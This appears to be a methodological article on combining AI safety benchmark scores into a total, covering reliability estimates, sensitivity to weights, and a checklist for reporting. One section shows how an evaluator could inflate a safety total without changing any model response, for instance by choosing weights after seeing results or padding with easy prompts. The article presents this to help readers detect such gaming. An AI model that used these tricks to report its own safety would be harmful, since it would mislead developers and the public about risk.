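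A better sign of trouble is that models do well on different benchmarks. This interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variation, more than the overall differences between models did. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, turns this comparison into a measure of reliability:

G = variance of lasting differences between models / (that variance + error variance)

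The error variance includes everything that could change the models' relative positions if someone chose other benchmarks or scaffolds. G is roughly the expected correlation between the models' totals and a second set of totals from new but similar benchmarks and scaffolds. The models would keep their relative positions if G were 1, while the first set of totals would not help predict the second if G were 0.

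Gringras estimated G at 0.251, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for lasting differences between models and about 4.5 points for error. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds instead of four of each would raise the projected G to 0.51, which is still low for a decision about releasing a model.

The 95% interval for G is 0.000 to 0.879, which covers nearly everything from a useless total to a very reliable one. It is this wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no usable sycophancy results. The estimate also changes a lot with the method. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini 3 Pro.

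The study found too little evidence to decide whether the total is reliable enough to base a release decision on. The interval doesn't show that the total is worthless, because a G of 0.8 would also be consistent with the data. Testing more models would help.

An early post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gives older figures (62,808 responses, 19.3% for benchmark choice and a G of 0.000) and concludes that no composite score had any reliability. The current version excludes 2,696 responses, including 2,000 that came from the wrong Gemini model, and no longer draws that conclusion.

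An evaluator can calculate a simpler version of G from any table of benchmark scores. For a simple average of K benchmarks, it is

G = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ var(s_k) / var(Σ s_k))

where the variances are taken over the models. This gives 0.37 for the six 2025 models on HELM Safety and 0.53 for the seven from 2026. With so few models, both estimates are again very uncertain, and a standard interval for either runs from 0 to about 0.9. G also depends on which models are in the comparison. A group with one terrible model and several good ones can have a high G even if the order of the good ones is mostly chance.

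None of these calculations accounts for how a benchmark asks and grades its questions. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with a different scoring method for each. The share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. An error bar calculated from only one format would not include that difference.

### Testing the weights

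Error bars also don't show whether a ranking depends on the weights. An evaluator can test this without running any model again:

1. Recalculate the totals with equal weights, weights based on size, and equal weights for each category of harm.
2. Leave out each benchmark in turn and average the rest.
3. Draw 10,000 sets of random weights. To make every possible set equally likely, draw one number per benchmark from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum.
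4. For each pair of models, count how often the order differs from the published one.

Here are the first two steps for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Weights | GPT-5's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.20 |
| Equal for each category | 0.44 |
| Number of prompts run | 0.63 |
| Full benchmark size | −0.77 |
| Equal, without HarmBench | 0.00 |
| Equal, without SimpleSafetyTests | 1.50 |
| Equal, without BBQ | 2.00 |
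| Equal, without AnthropicRedTeam | 1.25 |
| Equal, without XSTest | 1.25 |

GPT-5's lead depends on HarmBench, where it did better at refusing requests. On the other four benchmarks, the two models tie overall. Claude leads only under full-size weights, and that lead is within rounding error.

For this pair, we can calculate the share without random draws. Claude leads only on BBQ, by 0.02. When a model leads on one benchmark by a and trails by d_j on each of the others, the share of random weights that put it first is the product of a/(a + d_j) over those other benchmarks. Claude trails by 0.06, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, so its share is 1/4 × 1 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/9, or 11%.

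The same method, with a longer formula where a model has several leads, gives these results for the 2025 models:

| Pair, with the leader on the simple average first | Random weights that reverse the order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick | 17% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% |
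| DeepSeek R1, Grok-4 | 2% |
| Four other pairs | Under 1% |
| Five other pairs | 0% |

Most of this ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights. Among the 2026 models, however, GLM 5.1 ranks ahead of Grok 4.3 under 30% of random weightings.

Running both the named schemes and the random draws is worthwhile because they can give different results. Maverick and R1 swap places in only 6% of the draws, but they also swap under full-size weights, which someone might use. Gemini and Maverick swap in more of the draws but keep their order under both kinds of size weights.

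These percentages assume that extreme weights are just as plausible as moderate ones, and they depend on how the suite divides its prompts into benchmarks, so they aren't probabilities that one model is safer than another. An evaluator who thinks the weights should be nearly equal can draw them from a narrower distribution. *BenchScope* tried both approaches on its six capability benchmarks. When all sets of weights were equally likely, the top model changed in 38% of 10,000 draws, and 23 different models ranked first at least once. When the weights stayed closer to equal, the top model changed in 19% of draws.

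In 2024, Ailem and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts within a benchmark. The top two models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, swapped places in about half of the sets. On a test of summarising news articles, almost no pair of models ever swapped, so how much the weights affect the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept only questions that showed little sign of favouring particular families of models. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of close pairs (models from different families scoring within one percentage point of each other) swapped order. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random sets of the same number of questions, so having fewer questions explains only part of the change. A high correlation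 between two rankings is therefore weak evidence about the order of any particular close pair.

An evaluator can also vary prompts and weights together. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples a benchmark's tasks to estimate the probability that each model would hold each rank. For a safety suite, each round could resample the prompts within every benchmark (whole templates at a time for BBQ) and then draw new weights. The evaluator could then count how often each pair of models swaps order.

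Sorting models into a few groups is often more useful than ranking them all. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how well language models adjust their tone to a prompt, recalculated its ranking under several scoring rules. The same four models ranked highest and the same two lowest under every rule, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

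## Reporting an aggregate safety score

Readers can do most of these checks with only a table of benchmark scores and prompt counts, but they can't get either from a headline total. If an evaluator publishes the eight items below, anyone can recompute the total, try other weights and see what the total covers.

### What to publish

1. The claim in one sentence, with its target quantity. If the target is missing, people will read "95% safe" as a forecast for ordinary use. Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "observed frequency" instead of "probability", because a benchmark measures responses to specific prompts.
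2. Every benchmark score, with its metric and the number of prompts run. This prevents a strong total from concealing a weak result, and it exposes totals that mix pass rates with F1 scores. Individual responses are better still. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing them by default, partly because they help researchers find bad questions.
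3. The formula, the weights, the reason for them and the date when the evaluator fixed them. Someone who chooses weights after seeing the results can favour a particular model, even unintentionally. A dated public plan prevents this, but such plans seem to be rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled records on 635 benchmarks, and none had a link to a preregistered plan. (They filled in the records largely from existing databases, so they may have missed some.)
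4. Both the simple and the prompt-weighted average, with one named in advance as the main total. If an evaluator publishes only one, readers can't tell whether the other looked much worse.
5. The lowest benchmark score, right beside the total. Readers who see only an average may assume that the model did about equally well on everything.
6. The uncertainty, including at least the standard error from sampling prompts and a check on whether other reasonable weights change the ranking. Otherwise a lead of half a point can look like a finding. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks in their review acknowledge uncertainty, but typically through disclaimers, which don't help a reader decide which leads to ignore.
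7. Missing or excluded results, with the reason and the effect on the total. This prevents readers from comparing averages that cover different benchmarks.
8. The versions of the suite, the benchmarks, the judge model and the model under test. Yu and colleagues also want the judge's instructions recorded word for word, because small changes in wording can alter its verdicts. Without these details, a change in the test can look like a change in the model.

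### A weak claim, rewritten

The arithmetic behind the claim "Grok-4 is 95% safe across 98,000 prompts" would be right. Weighting HELM Safety's five benchmarks by their full size gives Grok-4 a total of 94.6%, and the full benchmarks contain 98,324 prompts.

HELM Safety runs only 2,944 prompts, so most of the 98,000 prompts were never given to the model. In an average weighted by benchmark size, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam have 99% of the weight. Readers also can't tell from the claim that Grok-4 scored 40% on HarmBench.

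A full report would start with a better sentence: "Grok-4 averaged 84% on HELM Safety's five benchmarks, weighted equally, but scored only 40% on HarmBench, which tests refusals of plainly harmful requests." The benchmark scores would come next:

| Benchmark | Metric | Prompts run | Score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Judges' average rating | 400 | 40% | 2.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Judges' average rating | 100 | 92% | 2.7 |
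| BBQ | Multiple-choice accuracy | 999 | 94% | 0.8 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Judges' average rating | 995 | 96% | 0.6 |
| XSTest | Judges' average rating | 450 | 97% | 0.8 |

The rest fits in a second table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Expected score on a random prompt from one of these five benchmarks, chosen at random |
| Main total | Simple average: 83.8% (95% interval from prompt sampling: 82.3% to 85.3%) |
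| Other average | Weighted by prompts run: 87.7% (86.8% to 88.7%) |
| Weights and reason | 20% each, treating the five risks as equally important. HELM Safety adopted this rule at launch, before Grok-4 existed |
| Lowest score | HarmBench: 40% (35% to 45%) |
| Other uncertainty | A different choice of benchmarks could easily move the simple average by 10 points or more |
| Missing results | None of the five. The total doesn't cover prompts designed to get around safeguards |
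| Versions | Scores from HELM Safety 1.16.0, prompt counts from 1.17.0. The judges at launch were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B; not confirmed for 1.16.0 |

The intervals treat prompts as independent, which is doubtful for BBQ's templated prompts. A report should disclose that the last row's scores and prompt counts come from different releases, and that the judges may have changed since launch. Neither problem affects the main conclusion, because no plausible correction would bring HarmBench's 40% near 95%.

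### Ways of flattering a total

Grok-4's total can rise a long way without a change in any of its responses:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the average weighted by prompts run instead of the simple average | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| Publish the average weighted by full benchmark size instead | 83.8% | 94.6% |
| Drop HarmBench from the simple average | 83.8% | 94.8% |
| Add one easy benchmark, with a score of 99%, to the simple average | 83.8% | 86.3% |
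| Add 50,000 easy prompts, with a score of 99%, to the prompt-weighted average | 87.7% | 98.4% |

Prompt-weighted averages are especially easy to inflate. Raising Grok-4's simple average to 95% would take 14 extra benchmarks with scores of 99%. Raising its prompt-weighted average to 95% would take about 5,400 extra prompts, which a program can generate from a few dozen templates. With 50,000 easy prompts added, the prompt-weighted average would still be 98.1% even if Grok-4 had scored zero on HarmBench.

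Choosing an average after seeing the results can mislead even if every developer calculates it correctly. Suppose the developers of the seven 2026 models each published the highest of three averages: simple, weighted by prompts run, and weighted by full benchmark size. Five would choose the simple average. Anthropic and Z.ai would choose the one weighted by full benchmark size, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 would come first with 99.3%, although it ranks fifth on the simple average.

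An evaluator can also raise a safeguard's average score by tuning its threshold for flagging a prompt separately on each benchmark. *Gate AI* uses one threshold for all 16 datasets in its headline results, but in its comparisons with competitors it adjusts the threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's false-alarm rate. The paper acknowledges that this slightly overstates Gate's F1.

A new version of a suite can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose HELM Safety had added an easy benchmark, and Grok-4's successor scored 99% on it but two points worse than Grok-4 on each of the original five. The successor's total would be 84.7%, compared with Grok-4's old total of 83.8%. The developer could announce an improvement even though the successor did worse on all five original benchmarks. Running Grok-4 on the new version would reveal the problem, as would comparing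 the two models on only the original five.

Differences in test setup can also affect scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations reported results for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%, the study's warning threshold.

Dropping a category is sometimes reasonable, for instance if its questions turn out to be faulty. The evaluator should then publish the average with and without it. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's Security AGI Lab, shows why readers need the separate figures. The lab tested its models on 93 benchmarks in four categories, and its overview chart gives four scores for the larger model, Yuvion-32B:

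| Tests | Who built them | Metric | Yuvion-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Public benchmarks | Macro F1 | 78.2 |
| Fixed adversarial prompts | The lab | F1 | 94.2 |
| Dynamic adversarial tests | The lab | 100 minus a combined score | 79.4 |
| Industrial use | The lab | Composite of in-house tests | 86.1 |

Yuvion-32B's four scores average 84.5. Excluding the public benchmarks would raise the mean to 86.6, but the lab designed all the remaining tests. Neither mean has a clear interpretation, because the four scores use different metrics. The chart shows the scores separately, so readers can see that the model scores lowest on the public tests, which outsiders can check most easily. It still beats GPT-5.4 on those tests, 78.2 to 72.2.

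However, the chart leaves out the general ability category, which shows whether safety training made the model worse at other work, and outsiders probably can't rerun the in-house tests.

### What existing guidance covers

Published guidance covers claims, uncertainty and versions fairly well but offers little help with weights. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports most of the guide's individual practices. It proposes that NIST recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside averages.

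Much of this guidance is about what models can do rather than how safely they behave. The NIST draft focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also suit other tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide explicitly excludes refusal testing, tests of how models tend to behave and the interpretation of results, so most of HELM Safety falls outside its scope.

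*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents templates, drafted for NIST, that may become an international standard. The base template for models requires only information that identifies the model. Evaluation is an optional field, so a developer could follow the template without publishing any scores.

The closest match to the eight items comes from a related field. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do research, recommends that evaluators report the intended claim, the data version, the scoring method, the sample and the unit of aggregation.

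| Guidance | What it asks for on aggregation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Adjust failure rates for how common each kind of request is | How to weight separate benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft, as described by Princeton University | Consider publishing results for individual items as well as aggregates | How to weight separate benchmarks |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Measure the parts of a broad concept separately | Whether and how to recombine them |
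| Amironesei and Dunietz | Nothing specific in the base template | Whether to publish results at all |
| Reuel and colleagues | Trace each score to its suite, benchmark, subset and metric | Which weights to use |
| Berriche and colleagues | Say how question scores become a task score | How task scores become a total |
| *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* | State the unit of aggregation | Which unit to choose |

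The tracing system that Reuel and colleagues built would have helped with the claim about 98,000 prompts. In one of their examples, GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", and the full record shows that this is its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a particular version of that test. Tracing a safety total the same way would lead a reader to HarmBench and its 40%, but the reader would still need the weights to recompute the total.

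Yu and colleagues supply a checklist with their ten recommendations and try it on AIR-Bench. They praise the benchmark for including an intermediate score between refusal and compliance, but fault it for reporting an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval and for not fully recording how its judge model was set up. They also criticise HarmBench's original paper for combining very different harms into a single attack success rate.

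These checks work well for a single benchmark, but a suite needs more. All five benchmarks in the suite could meet the recommendations while two of them had 99% of the weight. In its report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that combined several types of data, NIST says it intends to explore giving different indicators different weights. For now, evaluators have to go beyond the guidance and report the weights, the simple and weighted averages, and the lowest score.

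### If the headline is all there is

A reader who has only a total can still work out how bad the worst result might be. For a benchmark with weight w in a total T, the extreme case is a perfect score on everything else, so

lowest possible score = 1 − (1 − T)/w

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the total is 0.95. With five equally weighted benchmarks, none can have a score below 0.75. With ten, one of them could be as low as 0.50, and with 20 it could be zero. In a prompt-weighted average, the model could have failed every prompt on any benchmark with 5% of the prompts or fewer.

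It is then worth asking the evaluator a few questions:

- Which benchmarks are in the total, and how many prompts did the model answer on each?
- What was the lowest score, and on what kind of harm?
- Is this a simple or a prompt-weighted average, and what is the other one?
- Who chose the weights, and had they seen the results?
- Did the models in the comparison take the same version of every test, with the same judge?
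- Would a model that refused every request do well?

If the evaluator won't answer the first two, the total is useful mainly as advertising.

### When to refuse a total

Some decisions shouldn't be based on an aggregate score. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model and mainly worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. HarmBench's 56 prompts on chemical and biological harm make up 2.8% of HELM Safety's simple average. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 97.2%, or more than 99.9% if benchmarks were weighted by their full size.

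The developer should look at the result for that hazard alone and compare it with a limit set before the test. Even a perfect result might not be enough, because passing all 56 prompts would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, if the prompts are a random sample of similar requests. The developer would need many more prompts and other kinds of evidence, such as tests by experts.

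Severity is the other reason to look at the hazard separately. Researchers at Princeton University point out that in safety engineering, a system that fails rarely but catastrophically can be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. Weighting scores by severity only partly solves this, because good scores elsewhere can still offset a bad score on a severe hazard.

An evaluator should also not publish an aggregate score if nobody can say what it is meant to measure, or if the individual scores have no common scale. Separate scores are more useful in both cases.

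### Readers who need one number

Buyers and officials may not have time for this much detail. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and every policy participant raised the need for clear takeaways. Withholding an aggregate score might not help, because someone else could average the published scores with less care.

A short summary can still contain two numbers. "84% on average, 40% on harmful requests" takes a few seconds to read and would stop most people from thinking that Grok-4 is 95% safe. Similarly, the default view of an evaluation card has a plain-language summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use, and specialists can switch to a more detailed view. Amironesei and Dunietz also suggest different versions of a document for different audiences, though they warn that these take more work to maintain.

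Many buyers need to choose a model, and they can do this by setting a minimum score for each benchmark and using the average only to compare the models that pass. Of the six 2025 models, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score at least 0.90 on all five HELM Safety benchmarks. The 0.90 minimum is as debatable as any set of weights, and a buyer who cares more about some harms than others should set different minimums. But the buyer can see why a model fails. Grok-4, for example, meets four of the five minimums and misses the one for HarmBench by 0.50.
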